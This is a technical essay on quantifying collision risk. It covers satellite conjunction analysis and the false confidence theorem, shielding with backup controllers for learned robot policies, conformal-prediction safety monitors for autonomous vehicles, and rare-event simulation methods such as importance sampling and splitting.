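Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, give an example in which greater spread really does reduce the risk. Two satellites are on a collision course, and one is tumbling and can only fire its thruster in a random direction. The stronger the push, the more likely the satellites are to miss, because the push changes the orbit. Recalculating the same orbits from worse data doesn't change them, so the risk stays the same. Statisticians call uncertainty from random events *aleatory* and uncertainty from limited knowledge *epistemic*. The wind and the slips in the earlier examples were aleatory, whereas the randomness in satellite simulations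 is mostly epistemic.

The zeros in the table occur because tracking quality limits how large Pc can be. Even if the predicted miss is zero, Pc is at most about R²/2σ², which drops below 1 in 10,000 once σ exceeds 1.4 km. No tracking result can then trigger a manoeuvre. Balch and colleagues did this calculation for an earlier CARA threshold of 4.4 in 10,000. The threshold would flag 91% of impending direct hits when σ is ten times the combined radius, 65% at twenty times, and none beyond about 34 times. They say the ratio is usually above ten, since tracking errors usually run to hundreds of metres and can reach kilometres a week ahead. Lowering the threshold raises the σ beyond which it misses every collision, but no single threshold detects collisions equally reliably at every tracking quality.

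### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues argue that the problem comes from using a probability distribution to express uncertainty about a fixed fact. Probabilities must add up to one, so an analyst who assigns little belief to "collision" must assign the rest to "no collision", even when the data are too poor to support either strongly.

Their theorem extends this to any method that turns data into an ordinary probability density over an unknown quantity whose true value is θ. For any such method, there is a false proposition about θ to which the method will assign at least 99% belief in at least 95% of repetitions of the measurement. Such a proposition also exists for any other belief level and frequency below 100%.

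The proof uses a small region around the true value. Since the density is finite, a small enough region will almost always receive less than 1% of the probability. The proposition that the true value lies outside this region is false, yet it receives more than 99%.

One can construct such a proposition for any continuous distribution, so the theorem alone is no reason to give up probability. Balch and colleagues accept that the theorem matters only if the affected propositions are of practical interest, which one must check case by case. In orbit they plainly are. The small region is the 20 m circle, and when σ is 5 km it receives at most 8 millionths of the probability, whatever the tracking data are. So even if the objects are going to collide, the method will assign at least 99.999% to "no collision".

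Their alternative is to draw an error ellipsoid around each object's predicted position and manoeuvre whenever the two ellipsoids come within the objects' combined radius of each other. With ellipsoids four standard deviations in size, at most 0.227% of impending collisions would go undetected, provided the errors are normal and unbiased. This limit holds however poor the tracking is, because worse data make the ellipsoids larger and so lead to more manoeuvres.

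Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020) agree about the problem but prefer a different solution. In *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, they simulated 100,000 measurements at each of several noise levels for two satellites that were barely on a collision course. The standard method gave more confidence in a miss as the noise increased. Their own method, which they calibrate on how often the measured distance would mislead, wrongly gave more than 95% confidence in a miss only 5% of the time.

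But to be this reliable when σ is 5 km, their method needs a predicted miss of more than 12 km before it gives 95% confidence that the satellites will not collide. For the predicted miss of 200 m, their formula gives 99.9% confidence in a collision, because errors this large seldom make two objects appear so close, whatever their true distance. That figure is useful for controlling error rates over many conjunctions, but it is not the chance that these two objects will collide.

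### The case for keeping Pc

Out of a million conjunctions, all with a predicted miss of 200 m and σ = 5 km, about eight will end in a collision if the true positions are spread evenly over the encounter plane, which is plausible for debris over a few kilometres. Pc is then an accurate forecast for the group as a whole. But an operator who follows the 1 in 10,000 threshold moves none of the satellites, so all eight collisions happen. Balch and colleagues are concerned with those eight collisions, while defenders of Pc point out that preventing them would also take 999,992 unnecessary manoeuvres.

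Hejduk, Snow and Newman (2019), in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, make the operators' case. They agree that a low Pc based on poor data is not evidence of safety, and they classify such conjunctions as "no conclusion". But they would not manoeuvre by default, because a manoeuvre interrupts the mission and carries its own risks, such as a stuck thruster. They want positive evidence of danger first. On this view, Pc is for picking out dangerous conjunctions, not for certifying that a satellite below the threshold is safe.

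They also tested how many manoeuvres the alternatives would require, using about 11,000 past conjunctions of twelve NASA spacecraft. Two days before closest approach, when operators typically have to decide, the ordinary threshold required 48 manoeuvres among the conjunctions affected by dilution. A rule based on the highest Pc that better tracking might produce required 95. A version of the ellipsoid rule with 95% regions required 364, nearly eight times as many as the ordinary threshold. The manoeuvres would often have to be large as well; in the example with σ = 5 km, the satellite would have to move about 12 km to get clear.

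Hejduk and colleagues add that about 95% of the debris large enough to destroy a satellite was too small to track at the time, and that operators launched anyway. They see little sense in treating an ambiguous conjunction more strictly than the many that go undetected. This argument is weaker than the one about workload, because operators can often track a poorly tracked object again but cannot steer around one that is missing from the catalogue.

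### What operators do about poor tracking

The usual response is to collect more data. Errors are largest when a conjunction first appears, typically a week ahead, and shrink as new observations arrive and the prediction covers less time. Pc therefore tends to rise at first and then fall sharply if the objects are going to miss. Balch and colleagues also consider it prudent to wait for better data, but not for too long. A later manoeuvre has to be larger to achieve the same reduction in risk.

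NASA tells operators to check whether the data are good enough to act on before they decide, because a manoeuvre based on bad data can make matters worse. One warning sign is a prediction that covers a longer period than the observations used to calculate the orbit. In *Operational Implementation of a Pc Uncertainty Construct for Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis*, Newman, Hejduk and Johnson describe a method that gives analysts a range of possible Pc values when the size of the tracking errors is uncertain.

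The handbook also recommends acting whenever the predicted miss is smaller than the combined radius, whatever Pc is. This does little against severe dilution, because at σ = 5 km, the predicted miss for two objects on a direct collision course would be under 20 m only about 8 times in a million. NASA still recommends Pc as the main measure but encourages operators who want more protection to use a more conservative method, and gives Balch and colleagues' method as an example.

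The "maximum Pc" rule from the comparison above is one such method. The analyst shrinks the error distribution step by step, keeps the predicted miss fixed, and records the highest Pc. In one past conjunction, Hejduk and colleagues found that Pc could rise from 6 in a billion to no more than 5 in a million, so even a diluted result gave no cause for concern. In another it rose from 0.7 in a million to 4.6 in 10,000, well above the threshold. For the 200 m example, the maximum is 37 in 10,000, so under this rule the satellite would have to manoeuvre even at σ = 5 km. But the method assumes that new observations will leave the predicted miss unchanged, and with errors of several kilometres they would probably move it by kilometres.

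## Robots with a backup controller

A robot may have only a fraction of a second to choose its next action, and a simulation of the next few seconds cannot rule out an accident just after that. *Model predictive shielding* therefore uses simulation to check, before the robot carries out a proposed action, whether a cautious backup controller could afterwards bring it to a state in which it can stay safe indefinitely.

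The original 2019 version assumed that the robot moves exactly as predicted. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, Li and Xu, 2021) extended the method to robots subject to random disturbances by sampling many possible escapes.

### Checking for a way back

The robot's main controller is a learned policy, a neural network trained to do a task well. The backup policy only has to keep the robot safe, and it has two parts. A recovery policy, also a neural network, tries to bring the robot to rest, and a simple holding controller then keeps it there. For example, a car can rest with its brakes on, a drone on the ground and a walking robot standing upright. These resting states often have an *invariant set* around them, a region that the robot never leaves while the holding controller is running.

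At each step, the checker does the following:

1. Simulate one step of the learned policy, with a random disturbance.
2. Simulate up to N steps of the backup policy, with a new disturbance at each step.
3. Count the run as a success if the robot reaches an invariant set without first entering the forbidden region.
4. Repeat until K runs have succeeded or one has failed. If all K succeed, the robot takes the learned policy's action. If one fails, the backup policy chooses instead.

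A state is *recoverable* if the robot can take the learned policy's next action there and still return safely to an invariant set. Suppose first that there are no disturbances. The robot starts in an invariant set, so it can stay safe by remaining there. Whenever an action passes the check, the simulation has shown a safe route back from the state that follows. If the next action fails the check, the robot takes that route. It therefore always has a tested way to stay safe, however long it runs, even though no simulation covers more than N + 1 steps. Goodall and Belardinelli's Atari shield has no such tested fallback.

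*SAFTER* (2026), a related method, sets the same two conditions for a backup trajectory. The trajectory must stay safe throughout and end in a state from which the robot can remain safe. Without the second condition, a car could pass the check by avoiding every obstacle for N steps and ending at full speed in front of a wall.

Under this condition, a horizon that is too short makes the checker block more actions than necessary instead of missing the danger. The simulated recovery fails because the simulation ends before the robot can stop.

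*Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) points out that nobody has to prove in advance that the recovery policy works, because the checker tests it again at every step. A poor recovery policy makes the robot less useful, since more actions fail the check, but it does not weaken the guarantee.

In the ledge example, with standing still as the backup, the robot keeps walking until it is one cell from the drop. The next step would carry a 20% chance of a fall, and the chance that none of 59 simulated runs would include a fall is about two in a million. The robot therefore stops, almost certainly for good, which keeps it safe but prevents it from reaching the end of the path.

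### Where the robot can rest

The guarantee depends on the invariant set, which Bastani and colleagues derive mathematically. Their holding controller applies a correction proportional to the robot's distance from the resting state. Close to that state the robot's motion is nearly linear, and the controller multiplies the distance by some factor α below 1 at each step. Disturbances push the robot back out, and the linear approximation has an error that grows with the square of the distance. In simplified notation, a region of radius r is invariant if

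αr + d + cr² ≤ r,

where d is the largest possible effect of a disturbance and cr² is the largest possible error of the approximation. A robot within r of the resting state is then still within r after the next step.

For example, with α = 0.8, d = 0.005 and c = 1, any radius between about 0.03 and 0.17 works. A single disturbance could push the robot out of a smaller region, and the approximation is too poor in a larger one. If d exceeds 0.01, no radius works, so the robot cannot use that resting state as a refuge. The region must also lie entirely outside the forbidden region.

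The number of variables in the robot's state affects c but not the number of simulations. A more complex robot may therefore have a much smaller provable refuge, or none.

### A sample that grows with every step

With disturbances, an approved action can go wrong in two ways. A recovery that usually works may fail this time, and Bastani and colleagues allow this a probability of εt at step t. The K sampled runs may also all succeed by luck when the true chance of failure is εt or more, and they allow this a probability of δt. The zero-failure rule then gives the number of runs:

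K = ⌈ln(1/δt) / ln(1/(1 − εt))⌉.

The brackets mean rounding up. To protect the robot for an unlimited time, the allowances for all steps together must not exceed fixed totals, ε and δ. Bastani and colleagues achieve this by shrinking them over time:

εt = 6ε / ((t + 1)²π²), and δt = 6δ / ((t + 1)²π²),

where the first step is t = 0. Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, the allowances add up to exactly ε and δ. The resulting theorem has two levels. With probability at least 1 − δ, the checker's sampling produces a shield under which the robot stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − ε.

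The check soon needs a very large number of runs. For ε = δ = 0.05, it needs 114 at the first step, 640 at the second, about 26,600 at the tenth and about 4.2 million at the hundredth.

If the operator knows how many steps the robot will take, an equal split needs fewer runs. For 200 steps, each check needs about 33,200 runs, or 6.6 million in total, compared with about 1.2 billion under the shrinking schedule. Even 33,200 runs per action is usually too many for a robot that must react quickly.

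Bastani and colleagues therefore expect practical versions to use constant values of εt and δt. This limits the risk at each step but not over the whole run. With a 5% allowance per step, the allowances add up to 100% after 20 steps, after which the theorem no longer limits the total risk. The true risk may be far lower, since many steps carry almost none.

### Results in simulation

Bastani and colleagues tested the constant version with K = 59 and N = 100. The 59 runs correspond to ε = δ = 0.05 (0.95 in the paper, evidently a misprint). In one task, a cart had to move while keeping a pole within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of upright. In the other, a simple vehicle model called a bicycle had to get past two obstacles.

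They also changed both tasks after training to test whether the shield could protect a policy in conditions it had not learned to handle. They made the cart-pole runs five times longer and added noise to the state. For the bicycle, they made the obstacles four times wider and added noise to its actions.

The shielded robots had no violations in 100 random runs of each task. The learned policy alone was usually safe on the original cart-pole, but it always eventually had an accident on the original bicycle task and did very badly on both modified tasks. With no violations in 100 runs, the risk per run is below about 3% at 95% confidence. This is much better than the constant version of the theorem, which guarantees nothing for a run of 200 steps.

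Some of this safety came from the robots standing still. In about half of the original bicycle runs, the holding controller took over and the vehicle made no further progress, probably because an obstacle was in the way. On the modified bicycle task, the holding controller was in control almost all the time. Without the recovery policy (N = 0), only the holding controller was available and the robots made no progress. On the modified cart-pole, 25 recovery steps brought a large improvement, but going from 75 to 100 made little difference.

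The shield was much faster than its predecessor, which two of the three researchers presented in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019). The table gives the average time per step on the cart-pole. The times for the older method are estimates.

| ε and δ, per step | Runs needed by the new method | New method | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
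| 0.10 | 22 | 0.15 s | 11.88 s |
| 0.05 | 59 | 0.39 s | 56.92 s |
| 0.01 | 459 | 3.03 s | 1,958 s |

The older method uses its samples to estimate the whole region the robot might reach, and checks that region. The number of samples it needs grows roughly with 1/ε² and with the number of state variables. The new method counts only failed recoveries, so the number of samples it needs grows roughly with 1/ε. The older method was so slow that its designers used shortcuts in practice, which invalidated its guarantee.

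Even the new method is slow for a robot. The learned policy alone chooses an action in 0.2 milliseconds, about 2,000 times faster than the shield with 59 runs. Each simulated run takes about 6.6 milliseconds, and the hundredth check under the shrinking schedule needs so many runs that it would take nearly eight hours. Bastani and colleagues suggest setting a time limit and rejecting the action if the check has not finished by then.

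They also compared the shield with a program that verifies a cart-pole policy before use. That program took about 24 minutes to cover 25 steps, and its running time grew about a hundredfold between 10 and 20 steps. At that rate, 200 steps would take more than 10³⁰ years, though this is a very rough extrapolation. The two methods also have different purposes, since the program is meant to prove that a policy is safe without a backup, while the shield makes an unsafe policy usable.

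### When the theorem does not apply

The theorem assumes that disturbances are independent draws from a known distribution and never exceed a known size. It also assumes that the robot's motion varies smoothly with its state and action, with a known limit on how sharply it can change. The limit on disturbance size matters most for the invariant set, because a stronger gust could push a resting robot out of it. Bastani and colleagues state that the method also works if disturbances are correlated within a run, as in a gust that lasts several steps, provided each simulated run draws its own sequence.

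The theorem does not cover the modified cart-pole and bicycle tests, because they used Gaussian noise, which has no maximum. This mismatch is minor if extreme values are rare enough. A wrong distribution would be more serious, since every simulated run would contain the same error.

The guarantee lapsed more clearly in tests with the "half-cheetah" and the "ant", both legged robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Bastani and colleagues had no closed-form equations of motion for these robots, so they could not calculate how sharply the motion could change or derive an invariant set. They estimated the set with a sampling heuristic instead. A successful run then showed that the robot had reached a region where it could probably rest safely. Because there was no proof that it could stay there, its safety beyond the horizon was no longer guaranteed.

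In a version of the bicycle task where the vehicle had limited vision from a laser scanner, the shield approved an action only if the vehicle could still stop within the area it could see. All the tests were in simulation, so they show little about how well the shield would work despite model error on a physical robot.

### Calculating the risk instead of sampling

Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, argues that sampling becomes impractical when the permitted risk is very small. For a risk of one in 100,000 per step at 99% confidence, the formula above requires about 460,000 runs per check. (The paper gives 46,000, which fits a risk of one in 10,000.)

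Goodall's alternative keeps the backup policy and the invariant set but replaces the simulated runs with a calculation. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an error estimate to each prediction, learns the robot's motion from data. The shield calculates how the errors accumulate during a recovery and draws an ellipsoid around the predicted state at each step. An action passes if every ellipsoid avoids the forbidden region and the last one lies inside the invariant set. A smaller permitted risk makes the ellipsoids larger but adds no computing time. For a 100-step recovery on the cart-pole, the calculation took 6.5 seconds, while drawing 5,000 samples from the same model took 116 seconds.

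Unlike sampling, the calculation assumes that the possible states at each step follow a normal distribution. Goodall tested this assumption with 5,000 samples per step and found that it broadly held. On the obstacle-avoidance tasks, however, the distribution failed the test for skewness at every step from 12 to 20. The test can detect deviations too small to matter for most purposes, but a risk of one in 100,000 depends on the extreme tail of the distribution, and 5,000 samples contain very little information about that tail.

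The shield also allowed some violations early in training, before the model had enough data. On a simulated hopping robot with 11 state variables, the shield intervened at every step. The robot stayed upright for the full 1,000 steps, but the learned policy never controlled it. Goodall attributes such results to the difficulty of finding good backup controllers and large invariant sets for complex robots.

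### Backups that let the robot get on with its task

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) identifies one reason shielded robots get stuck. Model predictive shielding tests only whether the backup policy would work if it took over after the next step. Sometimes the backup policy would fail at that point but work if it took over a few seconds later. For instance, a robot halfway through a narrow passage might have no safe place to stop until it reaches the other end.

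A filter called gatekeeper also checks later switching times. It searches for the longest period the main controller can run before the backup has to take over, and lets the robot proceed if any such period exists. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts every action that model predictive shielding accepts, and sometimes more.

One test compared model predictive shielding with gatekeeper in a simulated hallway, where an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly swept through at twice the robot's top speed. The robot could hide in a pocket at the side. Under model predictive shielding, it retreated to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached and never reached its goal. Under gatekeeper, it waited for the obstacle to pass once and then reached the goal. The main controller controlled the robot for 87.5% of the steps under gatekeeper and 55.3% under model predictive shielding.

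These filters assume that the simulator predicts the motion exactly. With random disturbances, each extra switching time would give an unsafe action another chance to pass the check by luck. Gatekeeper tried about 100 switching times in the hallway. Dividing a 5% error allowance among them would raise the number of clean runs required for each switching time from 59 to 149.

*JEPA-Shield* (2026) applies a similar test to plans made with a learned world model. It follows each plan partway and then simulates stopping. Because the world model makes errors, the shield adds a safety margin, using conformal prediction to set the margin's size from past errors.

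The backup can also make progress towards the robot's goal. Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues, in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that brakes in front of an obstacle when it could safely steer around it. They add a planner that searches for the recovery with the best progress towards the goal, using only states from which the simple backup would still work. If the planner finds no such recovery, the simple backup takes over. The learned policy also trains on the planner's recoveries, so the shield has to intervene less over time. Across 13 benchmarks, the shield intervened 76% less often than ordinary model predictive shielding, and reward was 29% higher. The search grows exponentially with the number of steps planned, and this method also assumes exact predictions.

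*Policy Library CBF* (2026) simulates several fallback policies in parallel and uses one whose predicted trajectory is safe. The calculations take milliseconds on average. The paper tests the method on physical robots, a wheeled rover among pedestrians and a drone among virtual moving obstacles.

### Estimating a risk or finding an escape

Some robot safety filters sample the uncertainty to estimate how likely an action is to end badly, while others sample the robot's options to find a safe one.

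*Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* belongs to the first group. Its test case is two robot arms passing each other a box of uncertain mass and friction. Simulating the whole movement for every possible box would take too long, so the filter simulates it once with typical values and finds the moments when the grip is closest to slipping or a motor is closest to its limit. It then simulates only those moments again, one step each, for 2,304 combinations of mass and friction. If the result is too uncertain, the robot can first make a safe probing movement to learn more about the box.

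The resulting score is a weighted average of how close the grip or motor comes to failure, not the probability of a violation, so it can be low even when a small share of boxes would certainly slip. The method also doesn't provide a backup policy, and designing one is not trivial, because an arm that simply stops may still drop the box.

Some fast motion planners avoid obstacles reliably but can get stuck before reaching the goal. In *Statistical Runtime Verification for Geometric Motion Planning*, Kehler (2025) presents a program that simulates such a planner from many nearby positions in parallel, estimates which of them lead to the goal, and adjusts the planner to keep the robot among those positions.

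*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* belongs to the second group. Its filter approves an action if any of 757 sampled sequences of later control inputs is safe, and stores that sequence as the escape route. In the single-robot test, every sequence ends with the robot at rest, so the argument for safety beyond the horizon is the same as in model predictive shielding.

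If all 757 sequences fail, it is nearly certain that at most 10% of the sequences the filter would sample are safe. This sample size limits needless interventions and has nothing to do with the risk of an accident. Applying the zero-failure rule to safe sequences instead of violations would give the same assurance with 350 samples.

The filter's choice of samples also matters. The robot got stuck among obstacles when the filter concentrated its samples around one type of route, but reached its goal when the filter spread them over several types. In simulated intersections with three, four and five vehicles, the main controller alone caused collisions in 4, 12 and 15 of 100 cases. With the filter there were no collisions, although it intervened in 8, 21 and 38 cases.

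One safe sequence is enough only because this filter's simulator has no randomness. Suppose random disturbances made each of the 757 sequences fail half the time. If the filter simulated each sequence once, about 380 would look safe, and it would approve the action because of an escape that works only half the time. A filter that accounts for disturbances would have to test the chosen escape separately, for example with the 59-run check, using fresh disturbances.

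## Road vehicles: other drivers and rare crashes

Engineers can predict a car's own motion about as well as a robot's. Other road users are harder to simulate, because no equation gives the chance that a driver will brake, change lanes or run a red light. A traffic simulator therefore needs a model of human behaviour, which is usually its weakest part. Serious crashes are also so rare that thousands of ordinary simulations may not produce one.

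### Sampling what other drivers might do

In 2005, Broadhurst, Baker and Kanade proposed measuring the danger of a traffic scene by sampling the future paths of everything in it. *Collision Probability via Monte Carlo (P-MC)*, an entry in the Criticality Metrics catalogue, describes the calculation. Each object starts with a position and velocity, then moves according to a sampled sequence of control inputs, such as steering. Cars follow a simple model of a steered vehicle, and stationary obstacles stay where they are. A run counts as a collision if, within the time horizon, the car's outline overlaps another object's or the car leaves the drivable part of the road.

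Some paths are more plausible than others, so the method rates how desirable each path would be to the driver and makes desirable paths more probable. The collision probability is then

P(collision) = ∫ P(collision | U) P(U) dU,

where U stands for the control inputs of all the vehicles. The simulation supplies the first factor. The second, P(U), is an assumption about people.

Suppose an oncoming driver is waiting to turn across the car's path, and the two collide in 40% of the simulated futures where that driver turns too early. The estimated collision risk is then 0.8% if one driver in 50 turns too early, but 0.08% if one in 500 does. A car that brakes when the risk exceeds 0.5% would brake under the first assumption and drive on under the second, and running more simulations cannot show which is right. The catalogue rates the measure's validity as high but dependent on the models, and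 notes that no empirical analysis is available.

Newer systems learn driver behaviour from recorded traffic. But a recording shows how people reacted to the cars that were there, and a car that acts on its own predictions changes the traffic. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) measured the effect by having a model trained on recordings control a simulated car at a busy intersection for six seconds. The car collided in 1.4% of runs when it followed a single prediction throughout, and in 14% when it made a new prediction every half second. Each new prediction started from a situation that the model's earlier errors had helped to create. A model trained in a simulation that included the consequences of its own actions collided in 5.8% of runs at the same update rate.

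### Calibrating predictions with past errors

*Conformal prediction* uses past errors to set a margin of error around a new prediction, and it works with any kind of predictor. Suppose a model predicts where another car will be in two seconds. An engineer compares 99 of its predictions with what happened, sorts the errors by size and finds that the 95th smallest is 3 metres. The engineer then draws a circle with a radius of 3 metres around the next prediction. If the new case comes from the same kind of traffic, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case the car's true position is inside the circle. A less accurate model would produce a larger circle with the same 95% probability of containing the car.

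This 95% is an average over all situations. The circle might contain the true position 99% of the time on straight roads and only 70% of the time at intersections.

*Safety Evaluation of Motion Plans Using Trajectory Predictors* (Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety monitor called FORCE-OPT that uses this technique. A learned predictor gives several possible manoeuvres for each nearby road user, each with a probability and a bell-shaped distribution of positions at each time step. The monitor draws an ellipse around each distribution and sizes the ellipses so that together they contain a set share of the predicted probability in the smallest total area. It then enlarges them by a factor chosen so that 95% of the true positions in 35,220 past examples would have fallen inside. A plan fails the check if it enters the enlarged region. The check uses no random sampling and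 gives a yes or no instead of a collision probability.

In tests on recorded driving in Singapore, the predictor's regions meant to hold 99% of outcomes contained the true path only 55% of the time. To correct for this, the monitor had to make its ellipses 5.6 times as wide for predictions six steps ahead.

The recordings contained no collisions, so Chakraborty and colleagues created some by changing the car's timing so that it met another road user where their paths crossed. They also tested the monitor in Boston, although the predictor was trained only on data from Singapore. They compared the monitor with a worst-case calculation, which assumes that others may do anything physically possible.

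| Method | False alarms, Singapore | Missed collisions, Singapore | False alarms, Boston | Missed collisions, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated predictor | 1.2% | 33.3% | 1.2% | 51.9% |
| FORCE-OPT | 8.6% | 3.0% | 5.2% | 13.0% |
| FORCE-OPT with fallback | 13.4% | 0% | 9.9% | 3.7% |
| Worst-case calculation | 43.7% | 0% | 45.4% | 0% |

The rise in missed collisions from 3% to 13% is expected when new data no longer resemble the calibration data. However, the samples appear to be small (3.0% is one in 33, and 13.0% is seven in 54), so part of the rise may be due to chance. To deal with such changes in the data, the fallback tracks how well the predictions match what other road users do, and switches to a more cautious calculation when the match is poor.

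FORCE-OPT's regions contained the true path about 90% of the time in both cities, short of the 95% target. With 35,220 independent examples, random error in the calibration would normally explain less than one percentage point of this gap. A more likely reason is that the monitor calibrates each of six time steps separately, so a path has six chances to leave the region. The 5% allowance for misses also applies to each road user separately. With ten road users nearby, the chance that at least one leaves its region at a given step is 40% if they behave independently, and could reach 50% if they do not. Chakraborty and colleagues leave joint predictions for several road users to future work.

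Conformal prediction is also poorly suited to very small risks. Reducing the error rate to one in a million would take about a million calibration examples, and the size of the region would then depend on the single worst error among them.

### Importance sampling

Plain sampling has similar trouble with rare events. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) ran 2,000 simulations of another vehicle cutting in front of a commercial self-driving truck. The runs took 26 hours and produced no collisions. This result shows only that the collision risk in this scenario is below about 0.15% at 95% confidence.

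*Importance sampling* makes the rare event common in the simulation and corrects the count afterwards. Suppose a car crashes when a random disturbance x, such as a sensor error, exceeds 4, and x follows the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The crash probability is 3.2 in 100,000, so plain sampling needs about 3.2 million runs to estimate it with a relative error of 10%.

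The checker can instead draw x from a normal distribution centred at 4, so that about half the runs crash. Each crash then counts as only a fraction of a crash,

w(x) = p(x) / q(x) = exp(8 − 4x),

where p is the density of the real distribution and q that of the shifted one. A crash at x = 4 counts as about 1/3,000 and one at x = 5 as about 1/163,000, because larger disturbances are rarer in reality. The checker adds up the fractions and divides by the number of runs. The result is correct on average, and a relative error of 10% now takes only about 450 runs.

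A different q can do even better. The textbook chapter *Importance sampling* uses an exponential distribution that starts at 4, so every run ends in a crash and about 150 runs are enough. The ideal q would draw only crashes, in proportion to their real probabilities, and would give the exact answer every time, but constructing it requires knowing the probability the checker wants to estimate.

For a real driving system, nobody knows in advance which disturbances cause crashes. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) describes the cross-entropy method, a common way to search for a good sampling distribution q. The method simulates a batch of runs, keeps the most dangerous 1 to 20%, fits a new distribution to them and repeats the process with that distribution.

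### When a crash can happen in two ways

Suppose the car also crashes when x is below −4. The true risk doubles to 6.3 in 100,000. A checker that still samples from the normal centred at 4 will almost certainly never draw a value below −4, since the chance per draw is less than one in a thousand trillion. After 450 runs, its estimate is 3.2 in 100,000, half the true risk, with an apparent relative error of about 10%.

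The estimator is still correct on average, but only because a single draw below −4 would count as at least 26 billion crashes. The usual error estimate cannot reveal the problem because it comes from the same draws. Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, constructed cases of this kind in which a standard form of importance sampling was worse than plain sampling and, in some cases, had infinite variance. They solved this by giving explicit weight to the less likely ways for the event to happen. In the example, the checker can choose at random between a normal centred at 4 and one centred at −4 for each draw. This gives the right answer, again with about 450 runs.

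The checker would also have found the problem by trying to calculate a strict error bound. Inequalities such as Hoeffding's apply to weighted counts, unlike the Clopper–Pearson interval, but only if the checker knows the largest possible weight. Here the weight of a crash has no upper limit, because exp(8 − 4x) keeps growing as x falls, so the checker could not have calculated such a bound. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) develops bounds of this type, which hold for a finite number of runs.

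Recent methods are designed to cover several kinds of failure at once. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) adapts a mixture of distributions and reports accurate estimates for probabilities from one in 100 down to one in 100,000. In *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to map simulated outcomes to a simple bell-shaped distribution, where separate groups of failures are easier to find. For a simulated racing car, they first trained the network on 500,000 runs. So much simulation is easier to justify when engineers want to test many definitions of failure against the same outcomes.

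Importance sampling is also harder over long trajectories, because a trajectory's weight is the product of the weights at every step, so a few runs can dominate the total. It therefore loses an advantage of plain sampling, whose accuracy does not depend on how many random inputs a simulation has. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, say that earlier importance sampling methods do not scale to long horizons and large state spaces. To address this, they let the sampling distribution depend on the current state.

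### Restarting from near-crashes

*Splitting* reaches rare crashes in stages. The checker scores each run by how close it came to a crash, for example by the smallest gap between two cars. It discards the safer runs and replaces them with copies of the more dangerous ones, using fresh randomness so that the copies develop differently. It repeats this with a stricter cut-off until enough runs crash. The crash probability is the product of the shares of runs that pass each stage.

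If the crash probability is one in 10,000 and a tenth of the runs pass each stage, four stages are enough. With 1,000 runs per stage, the relative error is about 19%, provided the copies are effectively independent. Plain sampling would need about 280,000 runs for the same accuracy. With 4,000 runs, the same total as the four stages, plain sampling would produce no crashes two times in three.

The copies can vary in different ways. In *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024), a copy keeps the first part of a near-violation, and the simulator reruns the rest. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, instead make small random changes to the whole scenario, including the weather and the other drivers' behaviour.

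Norden and colleagues tested OpenPilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system, on a simulated highway with five other vehicles. Each run lasted up to ten seconds and counted as a failure if the car came within 0.1 seconds of a collision. About one run in 10,000 failed, or one failure per 1,250 miles. For failures this rare, splitting reduced the variance of the estimate by up to a factor of ten compared with the same number of plain runs. Plain sampling was more efficient for events more common than about one in 1,000.

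The failures occurred mostly in heavy rain or direct sunlight. In one, sun glare overwhelmed the camera, and the vision software correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planning software did not account for this uncertainty enough, and the vehicle accelerated into the other car. Testing either component alone would have missed the problem.

The failure rate is less reliable. Many OpenPilot cars also had radar, which the simulator could not reproduce, so they might have avoided some of the simulated crashes. The rate also depends on a learned model of highway traffic, and Norden and colleagues acknowledge that no search method can correct an unrealistic model.

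Splitting also requires a score that identifies early which runs are likely to end in a crash. Suppose the most likely crash involves a driver who runs a red light and is far away until the last two seconds. If the checker restarts runs from an intermediate moment and scores them by distance so far, it will discard the runs that lead to this crash. Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues show in *A large deviations perspective on the efficiency of multilevel splitting* that the stages have to follow the most likely path to the rare event, and that even then splitting often falls short of the best possible efficiency.

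### Neural bridge sampling

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020), replaced the sharp cut-offs of splitting with gradual ones. At stage k, their method samples runs from a density proportional to

p(x) × exp(−βₖ m(x)),

where m(x) is the margin by which run x avoids failure, or zero if it fails. The method raises βₖ from zero in steps. With βₖ = 1, a run that avoids failure by two units keeps 14% of its original weight, and with βₖ = 3 it keeps 0.25%. Failures keep their full weight throughout, so they make up a growing share of the sample.

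Each increase in βₖ reduces the total weight of all possible runs by some ratio. The failure probability is the product of these ratios and the share of failures in the final sample. The method estimates each ratio using a "bridge", a distribution between two neighbouring stages. The estimate is accurate only if the stages overlap well, so a neural network learns a change of coordinates that makes them more alike. The method also uses the gradient of the safety score, which shows how to change a run to make it more dangerous.

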